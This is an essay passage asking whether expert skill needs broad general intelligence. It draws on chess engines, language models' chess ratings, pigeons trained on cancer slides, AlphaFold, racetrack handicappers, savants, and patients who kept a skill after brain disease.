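Davis thought Hofstadter's prediction had failed but that Hofstadter was right at a deeper level. In his account, Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step outside the game, work out where Deep Blue was weak and steer play towards those weaknesses. If so, the overview Hofstadter described was an advantage in chess itself, though a year later it was no longer enough to beat Deep Blue. Davis had allowed for this, adding that a reasoner who can abstract would still be immeasurably more creative and adaptable than one who can't. That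 is plausible, but it is a claim about what general intelligence is good for, and Hofstadter's prediction was about what chess requires.

Hofstadter conceded the point as early as February 1996, when Deep Blue had won only a single game against Kasparov. He told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but one can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. In 2007 he admitted that he would not have expected the champion to lose to such a boring kind of program. Chess now seemed to him cerebral but without the emotional depth of music or literature, which he hoped would remain beyond computers. They may or may not, but he adopted this view of chess after the result, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

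### AlphaZero

Deep Blue's handwritten evaluation may have drawn on the general intelligence of the people who wrote it. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, had no such evaluation and learned from no human games. Its builders gave it the rules of chess and a way to learn by playing against itself.

At its centre is a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each legal move, *p*. The other is a forecast of the result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. At the start both are worthless, because the network's settings are random. Training then repeats a loop:

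1. Before each move, the program explores several hundred continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have turned out well so far, and moves that it has seldom tried. How often it explores each move gives a new set of probabilities, *π*, which is usually better than *p* because it reflects what happens further on.
2. The program picks moves for both sides according to *π* until the game ends. The result, *z*, is +1, 0 or −1.
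3. For positions from these games, training adjusts the network to bring *v* closer to *z* and *p* closer to *π*. The next games use the adjusted network.

Leaving aside a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large, the quantity that training reduces is

error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

where the sum runs over the legal moves *a*. If the network gave a position a forecast of 0.6 and the player then lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, a large error. The second term is smallest when *p* matches *π*. The network thus learns to produce at a glance what previously took a search, and the next search starts from better guesses.

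In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish used a handwritten evaluation function at the time. Bhaskar and colleagues note that it has since switched to a neural network.

*The Expertise Level* (Fulbright, 2022) describes AlphaZero as able to learn any game, since the same method also reached expert level in Go and shogi within hours. That claim goes too far. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so although the method is fairly general, the network that plays chess can't play Go, and the finished player is as narrow as Deep Blue. Nobody helped AlphaZero choose its moves, even if, as some will say, its designers supplied the general thinking.

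### A transformer that does not look ahead

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to play chess. Unlike Deep Blue and AlphaZero, it doesn't search while it plays. The researchers took positions from ten million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The transformer learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move alone. To play, it scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

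The transformer's strength is best given as an Elo rating, where only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, which is 76% for a lead of 200 and 91% for a lead of 400. Each website rates its own pool of players, so ratings from different sites aren't directly comparable. The transformer reached 2895 on Lichess in fast games against people. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) tested it against different versions of Stockfish and rated it 2682. Both ratings are at grandmaster level.

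Stockfish used search to produce the labels, but the transformer trained on them responds to a position without working through continuations, much as the Dreyfus brothers say a human expert does. It learned to do this from a table of positions and numbers, without a childhood or a body. This agrees with the exception the brothers made for chess in 1992, and it shows that the exception covers intuitive play as well as calculation.

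### Three ways to resist the counterexample

Someone who believes that every expert needs the whole of human thought might reply that chess is a closed domain, where a few pages of rules determine in advance which facts can be relevant. In an open domain such as translation, any fact about the world may be relevant.

Closed domains aren't necessarily easy. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists which of ten games have a known solution. Perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, and in Four in a Row the first player can always win. Nobody has solved chess, and complete tables exist only for endings with seven pieces or fewer. A chess program can't look up the right move in most positions, so it has to judge them, as a human master does.

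The reply replaces the claim that every domain requires a foundation as broad as human thought with the weaker claim that open domains do. It also doesn't defend Hofstadter's prediction, which was about chess. Denying that closed domains have real experts would mean denying that Kasparov was an expert.

Another reply is that the programs only search, and don't understand what they are doing. Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate show that Deep Blue lacked an understanding that any child has after a first lesson. But Deep Blue still played like a master, so master-level play doesn't require that understanding. Denying that such play is expertise changes the meaning of the word. Fulbright's paper shows how easily this happens. His model of an expert requires twelve skills, including understanding and teaching, and fourteen stores of knowledge, one of them common sense, so no chess engine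 would qualify, however well it played.

The newer programs may well have some understanding, too. Bhaskar and colleagues cite research on Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess engine whose internal states encode where the pieces stand, which moves are legal and what tactical continuations are coming. Other researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero. If this is understanding, it is limited to chess, which further weakens the strong form of the claim.

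The remaining reply, which Hofstadter later adopted, is that people play chess by other means than computers do. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in a profile quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He learned nothing from Deep Blue's victory about how Kasparov sees a chessboard. According to The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), which draws on the same profile, he complained that very few people were interested in how human intelligence works.

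Whether human masters rely on their general intelligence is a real question, and the relation between chess skill and intelligence scores is relevant to it. A program that plays differently from people can't answer it. But the 1979 prediction was about programs, and restricting the claim to people drops the part that Deep Blue tested.

### General language models at chess

The programs discussed so far have mastered chess but lack broad ability. General language models offer the opposite case. They learn from enormous amounts of text about nearly everything, including chess, and can discuss openings and define checkmate. If general ability produced chess mastery, they should play very well.

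For years, language models didn't play chess well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reports that an early attempt based on the language model GPT-2 lost every game to the weakest version of the chess engine Stockfish by making illegal moves. It also cites a 2023 estimate that put GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating at about 1750. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated a range of models on the chess.com scale by their games against an engine with adjustable strength. Only OpenAI's o3, on a low setting, did better than the average chess.com user, whose rating is 611. Magnus Carlsen's is 2839. These results are hard to compare because the scales differ, and because *LLM CHESS* also tests whether a model follows instructions, so a model can do badly there for reasons unrelated to its judgement of positions.

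Newer models are much stronger. In October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues published estimated ratings for two general models and their own chess-trained model, QUEEN, along with the median grandmaster's rating in fast games on Lichess. The last column applies the Elo formula to their figures.

| Player | Rating | Expected points in 100 games against the median grandmaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 | 50 |
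| QUEEN | 2697 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro would beat most people who play chess casually, but grandmasters would easily beat it. The best chess engines are stronger still. Bhaskar and colleagues treat these engines' evaluations as the correct answer when the engines have had enough time to search.

These two models are no longer the strongest. Plomecka and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle, rated 39 general models in November 2026 by having them play one another at ten games. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon was rated about 1648 and GPT-6 Astra about 1437, so Carbon would be expected to take about 77% of the points in games between them. The scale sets the weakest model to zero and includes no humans or engines, so a rating of 1648 on it isn't comparable to a club player's 1648. We can't tell from it whether Carbon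 has closed the gap with grandmasters.

Carbon also ranked first across all ten games, so general strength and chess strength are probably related. The connection is loose, though. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247 and 243, but Opus 5 won their match-ups at the other board games of pure calculation and not at chess.

For the two models on the Lichess scale, wide general ability was not sufficient for expert chess. This result doesn't show whether it is necessary. People who think a chess master needs common sense don't claim that common sense is enough, so a broad system that plays badly is consistent with their view. The evidence against necessity comes from Deep Blue, AlphaZero and the transformer that doesn't search.

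The gap bears on the idea that breadth reduces the resources needed for expertise. QUEEN is about a thousand times smaller than the frontier models it outplays, so a specialised model looks more efficient for someone who only wants good chess. Someone who has already paid for a general model for other reasons gets a decent chess player at no extra cost, which is a different kind of saving. The gap may also narrow further. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* trained a Llama language model on chess and estimated its rating at 2630, so training, rather than the type of network, probably holds general models back. If a future general model reaches grandmaster level, it will matter how much chess its developers put into the training and whether it runs Stockfish in the background, since the expertise would then be Stockfish's.

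QUEEN combines the two approaches. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted a player that could explain its moves, so they connected a version of Leela, which already plays at a nearly superhuman level without search, to a small general language model. They trained only the connection between the two networks, starting with questions such as which pieces stand on a given file and progressing to which pieces would be under attack after a series of moves. They also gave the language model new symbols for the pieces, partly because what it had learned about bishops and knights outside chess might interfere.

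They then gave it 15,000 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, after which the model wrote fluently but recommended poor and sometimes illegal moves. They improved it with a loop modelled on AlphaZero's. The model analysed the positions its candidate moves led to, combined the results into a better explanation of the original position, and learned to produce that explanation directly. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

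Most of QUEEN's chess knowledge presumably came from Leela, and most of its English from the language model. The final version of QUEEN writes explanations almost as coherent as GPT-5.6 Sol's, though language models judged the coherence, and whether a human student would learn much from the explanations is a separate question. Leela could play chess without the language model, but to explain its play in words, Bhaskar and colleagues used a model with much broader training.

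## Pigeons reading tissue slides, and a program that predicts protein structures

People invented chess and wrote down all of its rules, but an expert on tumours or proteins has to deal with whatever nature produces. Pigeons have learned to sort images of breast tissue, and AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither has anything like human common sense. But people chose both tasks and supplied the correct answers for training, so the essential part may still have come from human thought.

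### How the pigeons learned

Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, taught pigeons to tell malignant breast tissue from benign. Each bird, kept slightly hungry, worked in a box with a touchscreen. When it pecked a white square, an image of stained tissue appeared. After the bird pecked the image several times, a blue and a yellow button appeared on either side of it, one meaning malignant and the other benign. A correct choice earned a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the same image came back until the bird chose correctly.

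Eight birds took part in the tissue experiment, four with colour images and four with images in a single hue. Each trained on 24 images, half of them showing malignant tissue, in 144 trials a day. The birds with colour images began at 50% correct, which is chance, and reached about 85% in 15 days.

The pigeons might have memorised the answers, since pigeons can remember more than 1,800 images and these had trained on only 24. To check, the researchers mixed in 24 images that the birds had never seen, and gave food for either answer so that the birds could not learn from the test. On the first day, the birds scored 87% on the familiar images and 85% on the new ones. After more training at each higher magnification, they did about as well.

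The birds could also have been relying on brightness, since the malignant samples tended to be darker. The network in the tank legend made a similar mistake when it learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The four birds with single-hue images provided a check, because the researchers had also evened out the brightness and contrast of those images. These birds learned their training images just as well, but scored only about 70% on new ones. Colour and brightness probably explain part of the first group's success, though the pattern of the tissue was enough for a score well above chance.

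Levenson and colleagues also pooled the votes of the four single-hue birds, so each image got zero to four votes for cancer. They measured performance by the area under a curve, which is the chance that a random malignant image gets a higher score than a random benign one, counting ties as half. The individual birds had areas between 0.73 and 0.85, and the flock had 0.99. Pooling helps when the birds make their mistakes on different images. Levenson and colleagues describe the flock's figure as 99% accuracy, which is a different measure. The birds had also already trained on all 48 images, so the figure doesn't show how well a flock would do on new patients.

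Even the 85% falls short of expertise, because the researchers had picked fairly straightforward examples, which a trained pathologist classifies easily. The pigeons show that an animal with no language and no idea what cancer is can learn a good part of a skill that people need considerable training to master. But they are not a sound counterexample to the claim that every expert needs a foundation as broad as human thought.

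In earlier experiments, pigeons had learned to distinguish cats from cars and Monet's paintings from Picasso's. The birds therefore brought a general ability to learn to the tissue slides, and their success is compatible with the weaker claim that expertise requires such an ability.

### The masses they could only memorise

The researchers then tried two tasks with mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, using four birds for each task. One task was to detect tiny specks of calcium that can accompany cancer, and the other was to decide whether a mass was malignant. The table shows the scores from the first day of testing with new images.

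| Task | Training images per bird | Correct on familiar images | Correct on new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast tissue, in colour | 24 | 87% | 85% |
| Calcium specks | 20 | 83% | 69% |
| Breast masses | 20 | 71% | 50% |

The birds did reasonably well with the specks, perhaps because finding small white dots in a cluttered picture is a lot like finding seeds on the ground. Radiologists had scored 97% on the images without specks and 70% on those with them, but they had to search whole mammograms, while the birds saw only small regions.

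The birds trained on the masses for 80 days. Two reached about 80% accuracy on the training images, and the other two about 60%. On new masses, all four did no better than chance, and their accuracy averaged 44% over the next four days.

Radiologists had scored about 80% on these masses, so anyone who looked only at the training scores would have concluded that two of the pigeons were as good as radiologists. The failure matters as much as the success because it shows that a high score can come from memory alone, and that a test on new images can reveal this. The result on tissue slides is much more convincing because the pigeons could have failed the same kind of test, as they did with the masses.

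Another possible explanation for the failure is that judging masses requires some understanding. A star-shaped edge can be a sign of malignancy, and a radiologist who knows that cancers invade the tissue around them has a reason to look for one. But each bird had only 20 masses to learn from, far fewer than any radiologist sees in training. An experiment with a thousand masses would help to separate the two explanations. Even if understanding is necessary, it might only be an understanding of tumours, which is far less than the whole of human thought.

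### What else a pathologist does

The World Economic Forum's *Can pigeons detect breast cancer?* (2015) says the birds learned pathology "in an extremely narrow sense". Gizmodo adds that a human pathologist, unlike a flock of pigeons, can make decisions in context.

The birds saw small fields of view that a pathologist had already selected. In a hospital, the pathologist examines the tissue the surgeon removed, decides which parts to put on slides, and searches each slide for the places that matter. If she finds cancer, she has to say what type it is, how aggressive it looks, and whether it reaches the edge of the tissue, in which case the surgeon may need to operate again. She orders more stains if the first leaves her in doubt. When a slide doesn't fit the patient's history, she considers whether somebody has swapped two samples. Then she writes a report the surgeon will understand correctly,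 including how sure she is.

Sorting slides is therefore one part of a pathologist's expertise. Some other parts, such as judging how aggressive a cancer looks, also depend on recognising patterns, and a narrow system might well learn them the same way. Suspecting that a sample has been swapped is different, because it draws on knowledge of how hospitals work and how tired people make mistakes.

A system that did all of a pathologist's work using narrow components would still need a way to choose the right component for each case and to notice when none fits. That could be another narrow skill, or it could require common sense. The pigeon experiments don't show which, because the researchers made all such decisions for the birds.

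### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can write the chain as a sequence of letters, one for each amino acid. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that laboratories had found the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

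Nobody can look at a string of three hundred letters, each standing for an amino acid, and see the protein's shape. MYCIN's rules came from specialists who could already choose antibiotics, but AlphaFold's builders had no such specialist to copy, so they trained it on protein structures measured in laboratories.

For much of the history of protein structure prediction, methods with human input did better than fully automatic ones, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). But these people were guiding software, and their results usually fell far short of experimental accuracy.

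AlphaFold starts by searching databases for related proteins, many of them from other species, and lining up their sequences. The sequences contain clues to the protein's shape because, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains, amino acids that touch each other tend to mutate together. If one becomes bulkier, for example, its neighbour may have to become smaller for the protein to keep working. So when two positions far apart in the chain keep changing together, they are probably close in the folded protein. The program also looks up the structures of a few related proteins, if any are available.

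A neural network then works on two tables, one holding the lined-up sequences and the other an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. It has 48 blocks, and each block uses the tables to revise each other. The builders arranged some of these revisions around triangles, because the distances in any real shape have to be consistent. For positions A, B and C,

distance(A, C) ≤ distance(A, B) + distance(B, C)

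The last part of the network places the amino acids in space. They all start at the same point, and the network shifts and turns each one until they form a structure. The result then goes back to the start of the network, which refines it.

The training data were protein sequences and structures, with no text about biology or anything else. The team first trained a network on structures determined in the laboratory, then used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences. They then trained a new network on a mixture of the laboratory structures and the first network's highest-confidence predictions.

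### The blind test

Every two years, an assessment called CASP tests such methods on proteins whose structures laboratories have found but not yet released. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, teams typically receive the sequences and have three weeks to return their predictions. AlphaFold's second version, described above, took part in the fourteenth round in 2020.

To measure the error, the assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one as closely as possible. If *dᵢ* is the distance between the predicted and actual location of position *i*, and there are *N* positions, then

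error = √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *N*), with *n* = *N*

Jumper and colleagues report a version of this measure that leaves out the worst 5% of positions. AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the next best method's was 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The entries were anonymous, and *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recounts that one assessor thought the group behind these predictions had either nearly solved the problem or cheated.

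Only the comparison with human-guided teams bears on expertise. *Protein Structure Prediction* scores the entries on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. AlphaFold averaged 0.91, and the best human-guided group listed averaged 0.74. On the 23 hardest targets, which had no detectable relatives among the known structures, their scores were 0.84 and 0.61.

AlphaFold's team could also intervene in its predictions during the assessment, because DeepMind entered it as a human group, not as an automatic server, according to *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. This would be a serious problem if the assessment were the only evidence, but Jumper and colleagues also tested the program on 3,144 more recent protein chains that had no close relative among the training structures. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, and it is hard to believe that anyone adjusted thousands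 of predictions by hand.

AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, whereas MYCIN had no way to recognise a case beyond its limits. AlphaFold's estimates match its actual accuracy fairly well (a correlation of 0.76), so a program evidently doesn't need general knowledge to give some warning of its mistakes.

For predicting the structure of a single protein, AlphaFold is therefore a sound counterexample to the strong form of the dependence claim. It did better than skilled practitioners using their own software, had no knowledge from outside its domain, and needed no human correction of its output.

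### Weak points and successors

Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially when AlphaFold can find fewer than about 30 related sequences. The program was also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein chain.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the method to other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. In that year's CASP, predictions of single proteins improved almost not at all, probably because they already matched the experimental results to within about the experiments' own uncertainty. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found the new version slightly better than its predecessor on complexes of several proteins, but the difference disappeared when the older program generated a very large number of candidates.

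Predictions were worse on other tasks. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that predictions for RNA were almost all poor unless a related structure was available, and that neural networks did no better than traditional methods. Antibodies bound to their targets were still difficult to predict. Ten targets could take on several distinct shapes, and participants predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one of them. AlphaFold 3 placed drug-like molecules on proteins better than any participating group, but only about half of its predictions were accurate enough to satisfy a working chemist.

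These failures are unlike MYCIN's advice for the cholera patient. A person with common sense could have seen the danger in that advice, but common sense doesn't help predict the shape of an RNA molecule. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the trouble with RNA most likely arises because far fewer structures are available for training. For antibodies, they point to the lack of evolutionary clues about how the two molecules fit together. They expect more data, better algorithms and combinations with physics-based methods to work, and all of these remedies are specialised.

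Newer systems follow this pattern. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, claimed that its system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with drug-like molecules. In May, the biomedical institute Biohub released ESMFold2. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that it is based on a model trained on billions of proteins, including ones from soil and the ocean. That training is broad, but only within proteins. Biohub used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures and says that it outperforms AlphaFold 3. A computational biologist who found the first version weak on unusual proteins wants to know whether this one is better.

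### The people behind the bird and the program

The strongest objection to both cases is that the pigeon and the program were the last stage of a process that needed broad human understanding throughout. A pathologist chose the tissue images and knew which were malignant. The experimenters designed the rewards, and even raised the number of pecks required when a bird was learning too slowly. AlphaFold depended on a public collection of structures that biologists had spent decades building. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that even after decades of labour, experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Engineers then built knowledge of geometry and evolution into the network.

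The facts are right, but they concern how the expert came to exist, while the strong form of the claim is about what the expert must have. If we credit an expert with everything its makers understood, we must also say that a pocket calculator has common sense, because the engineers who designed it did. Relying on its makers doesn't disqualify AlphaFold, just as relying on the specialists didn't disqualify MYCIN.

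The knowledge that passed from the makers to AlphaFold was mostly specialised. The biologists who measured the proteins knew that people bear grudges and that shops close at night, but their measurements contain none of this.

The objection does support a different claim, that a narrow expert can only come from makers who are not narrow themselves. This fits the pigeons and AlphaFold, as well as AlphaZero, whose designers chose the game and the method of learning. The claim may be true in general, but the evidence is biased because only people have ever wanted tissue slides sorted or protein structures predicted, so every example was bound to involve people.

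This claim matters most when a narrow expert still needs the people who made or trained it. Levenson and colleagues showed the birds compressed versions of images they already knew, such as a hospital might use to save storage space. Accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 79% with moderate compression and 73% with heavy compression. After 15 days of rewarded practice, it rose to 92% and 90%. The birds adapted, but only because somebody had prepared the new images and knew the right answers. In a field that keeps changing, they would always need this kind of help, much as MYCIN always needed a doctor.

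AlphaFold needs less of it, because proteins don't change from year to year as hospital equipment does. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026) reports that DeepMind has dissolved the team, but the prediction server remains available. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that DeepMind had picked protein structure because it offered a clear way to show whether they had succeeded. Recognising such a problem took judgement that AlphaFold doesn't have, and DeepMind may now be trying to automate some of that work too. *Google DeepMind desfaz equipe premiada com Nobel para reforçar aposta em IA* (Exame, 2026) reports that DeepMind has moved from teams devoted to a single scientific problem towards systems that use its general model, Gemini, to assist researchers and perhaps eventually carry out parts of the scientific method.

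## People whose expertise is out of step with their general ability

Nearly every human expert acquired common sense as a child, before specialising, so ordinary experts can't show whether their expertise depends on it. People whose skill and general ability don't match are more informative. Some have an outstanding skill but low scores on intelligence tests. Others lose much of their knowledge or language to brain disease but keep a skill they learned earlier.

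Psychologists usually measure general ability by IQ, a score on a set of varied mental tests. The average is 100, and about one person in fifty scores below 70. IQ is not the same as breadth of understanding.

### Forecasting the odds at a racetrack

The best-known study of this kind, Ceci and Liker's *A Day at the Races* (1986), tested 30 men who had spent years going to harness races, in which horses pull light carts. Each man looked at the published records of the horses in ten races and forecast the final odds. The researchers counted a man as an expert if he named the favourite in at least nine races and put the top three horses by odds in the right order in at least five. Fourteen men qualified. Since the final odds depend on how the public bets, these men were good at predicting the judgement of other bettors, but not necessarily at picking winners.

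The men then compared a series of unnamed horses with a standard horse, so that the researchers could work out how they combined the facts. A simple bettor might give each fact a fixed weight and add up the results:

score = *a* × (closing speed) + *b* × (position on the track)

But a horse that runs on the outside of a bend covers more ground, so a slow finish from the outside may be more impressive than a faster one from the rail. To capture this, the formula needs another term:

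score = *a* × (closing speed) + *b* × (position) + *c* × (closing speed × position)

The last term is an interaction, meaning that the importance of one fact depends on another. The experts' choices fitted a model with interactions among as many as seven variables, including the driver's skill, the state of the track and the quality of the opposition. The non-experts relied on such combinations much less. Yet the experts' average IQ was 100.8 and the non-experts' was 99.3, and some experts with low IQs used more complex reasoning than non-experts with high IQs. Ceci and Liker concluded that this kind of reasoning had little to do with IQ.

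Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry reanalysed the data in 1988, and *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reports their results. Among the experts, IQ correlated positively with the number of favourites named correctly (*r* = 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Among the non-experts, the correlation was negative (−0.25). Correcting for unreliable measurement changed the figures to 0.59 and −0.42.

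Ceci and Liker replied the same year in *Stalking the IQ-Expertise Relation: When the Critics Go Fishing*, and the jibe in the title had some basis. With 14 people, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.22 to 0.74, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.13). The experts' scores on this measure could also hardly vary, because they were classed as experts for naming nine or ten favourites. The correction doesn't solve any of these problems, because it enlarges a correlation to make up for noise in the measurements without removing the noise.

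The same weakness undermines the original conclusion. Hunt (2011), in *What Use Is Intelligence?*, uses the racetrack study as his example of a study too small to detect anything but large relationships. In a group of 14, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link between IQ and handicapping skill would probably have gone unnoticed. Hunt (1995) had already listed the study among the works that persuaded readers that IQ had little to do with life outside school, and noted that some of the researchers behind them had since recanted.

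The study shows that a man of average or below-average IQ can learn to weigh many interacting facts. This is evidence against the view that complex expertise requires a high IQ. It is hardly evidence against the claim that every expert needs a foundation as broad as ordinary human thought, because a man with an IQ of 85 has such a foundation. He talks, keeps a job, follows the plot of a film and knows why a driver might hold a horse back. Testing the strong claim requires people who lack much more of this foundation.

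### Savants and the calendar

A savant has a striking skill and a serious general disability, and many savants are autistic. In 1965 the psychiatrist William Horwitz and colleagues described identical twins with IQs between 60 and 70 who could name the day of the week for dates centuries away. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, who met them later, found that they could not reliably do simple addition.

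Their feat is less mysterious once we see how regular the calendar is. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a given date falls one weekday later each year, or two if a 29 February has come in between. For the years 1900 to 1999, we can therefore find the weekday by adding four numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7:

weekday = remainder of (day + month number + years since 1900 + leap years since 1900) ÷ 7

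A remainder of 0 means Sunday, 1 means Monday and so on. The month number is what is left over when we divide the days before that month into weeks. Before 1 May there are 120 days in an ordinary year, which is 17 weeks and one day, so May's number is 1. (For January and February of a leap year, one subtracts 1 from the total, because the extra day has yet to come.)

Take 11 May 1997, when Deep Blue won its last game against Kasparov. It was 97 years after 1900, with 24 leap years since then:

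11 + 1 + 97 + 24 = 133 = 19 × 7, remainder 0

It was a Sunday.

Calendar savants don't need to calculate the weekday of every date from scratch. Only 14 different calendars exist, because a year can begin on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year. Within a century, these calendars repeat every 28 years. A date's weekday moves forward one day each year, plus one for each of the seven leap days, which makes 35 days, or exactly five weeks. Someone who knows that 11 May 1969 was a Sunday can therefore infer that 11 May 1997 was too. The psychologists Neil O'Connor and Beate Hermelin, who timed calendar savants in the 1980s, found that they took longer to answer for more distant years and used regularities like the 28-year cycle. So the savants have learned some of the calendar's structure as well as individual dates, probably by poring over calendars for a very long time.

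Few people would do as well, so the twins meet the standard of performance. But the example is weak because the domain is so small. It has only 14 calendars, and a short program can master it too, so one might fairly doubt whether it is evidence of anything about medicine.

Music is a larger domain. In 1985 O'Connor and Hermelin, with John Sloboda, described an autistic man with an IQ of about 60 who listened to a piano piece by Grieg and within minutes could play it nearly perfectly from memory. A professional pianist did far worse. With a piece by Bartók that did not follow the usual rules of harmony, the savant's advantage disappeared. He evidently relied on his knowledge of conventional harmony rather than recording the notes mechanically, just as chess masters rely on the patterns that arise in real games.

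### Christopher's languages

Christopher, an Englishman born in 1962, is the savant whose skill seems hardest to separate from ordinary understanding. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied him for many years. He can't look after himself, has trouble finding his way around, and could not learn to play noughts and crosses. Yet he can read and, to varying degrees, speak or write some 15 to 20 languages. His scores ranged from about 40 to 76 on tests that depend little on language, but on a picture-vocabulary test he scored 121 in English, 114 in German, 110 in French and 89 in Spanish.

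Smith and Tsimpli taught Christopher Berber, a North African language, which he enjoyed and learned quickly. They also taught him Epun, a language they had invented to include rules no human language has. One of these rules marked emphasis by adding an ending to the third word of the sentence, whatever it was. Neither Christopher nor a comparison group of university students worked it out. But the students did master some of Epun's other unnatural rules, which Christopher found very hard. They could presumably treat those rules as puzzles, using a general ability that Christopher lacked but seems not to have needed for a real language.

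He is an expert at learning vocabulary and word endings, perhaps one of the best alive, but his word order in foreign languages often follows English. When he translates, he goes quickly from word to word and may produce nonsense without being troubled by it. He is not an expert translator, because he can't do the part of translation that requires understanding the text.

A defender of the strong claim can also point out how much savants have. Christopher sees, remembers, speaks fluent English and knows what people, houses and newspapers are. The musical savant can recognise a tune, want to play it and sit down at a piano. Compared with Deep Blue, either man has an enormous amount of common sense. Their IQ scores may even exaggerate what is missing. In 2007 the researcher Michelle Dawson and colleagues found that autistic people scored on average 30 percentile points higher on a test of abstract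 patterns than on the standard IQ test. (Christopher's 76 was on that kind of pattern test, so this doesn't explain his low scores away.)

I think the objection is sound, but making it concedes more than it seems to. The strong form of the claim requires a base as wide as ordinary human thought, and someone who can't look after himself or follow noughts and crosses has a much narrower one.

Savants can't refute the remaining, weaker claim that an expert needs some large part of human thought, because every person who can take a test has perception, memory and usually a fair amount of language. Only the machines and the pigeons lack so much of human thought that their expertise could refute it.

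### Skills that outlast knowledge or language

Semantic dementia is a brain disease that gradually destroys a person's knowledge of what words mean and what things are. A patient may look at a picture of a zebra and call it a horse, then later an animal, and finally have no idea what it is. Memory for recent events remains fairly good at first.

Some skills last surprisingly long. In 2001 Marinella Cappelletti and colleagues described a patient, IH, who had lost the meaning of most everyday words but could still do multi-digit arithmetic. In 2010 Rohani Omar and colleagues described a trained musician with the disease who still recognised compositions and could read musical symbols, but was very bad at recognising instruments by their sound or the emotion in a piece. This uneven loss suggests that "music" may be too broad a name for one skill.

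Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage such as that caused by a stroke, gives a different test. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe aphasia who could no longer use grammar to understand a sentence, so they could not reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man". But they could tell 5 − 10 from 10 − 5, where order matters in much the same way. They could also solve problems with brackets and produce a series of numbers between 1 and 2. They were apparently not using the grammar of their language to keep track of the structure.

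This is ordinary school-level competence, so it doesn't meet the standard for expertise, but the work of the Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin does. He kept composing after strokes left him with severe aphasia, and finished his fifth symphony in 1962, the year before he died. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, who examined him, reported that his music had kept its quality while he struggled to speak or understand speech.

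All these people learned their skills while their brains were healthy, so their cases can test whether a skill needs the rest of a person's knowledge to keep going, but not whether the person needed that knowledge to learn it. Shebalin, for example, had used language to take lessons, read scores with his teachers and discuss other people's music for some forty years before he had a stroke.

Savants are more useful for the question about learning, since most were disabled from early childhood, but their skills are often narrower than the profession they resemble. A composer who never had much language or general knowledge, but wrote symphonies as good as Shebalin's, would provide the missing evidence that someone can learn a whole profession without them.

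The losses are also incomplete. Shebalin kept his understanding of people and objects, and aphasia patients can often shop, cook and play cards. IH is better evidence about breadth because he lost much of his general knowledge, but he did not lose all of it. And even if a skill survives intact, the patient may not be able to use it sensibly. Someone who can multiply prices but no longer knows what a lemon is will have trouble running a grocer's shop.

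### What intelligence predicts

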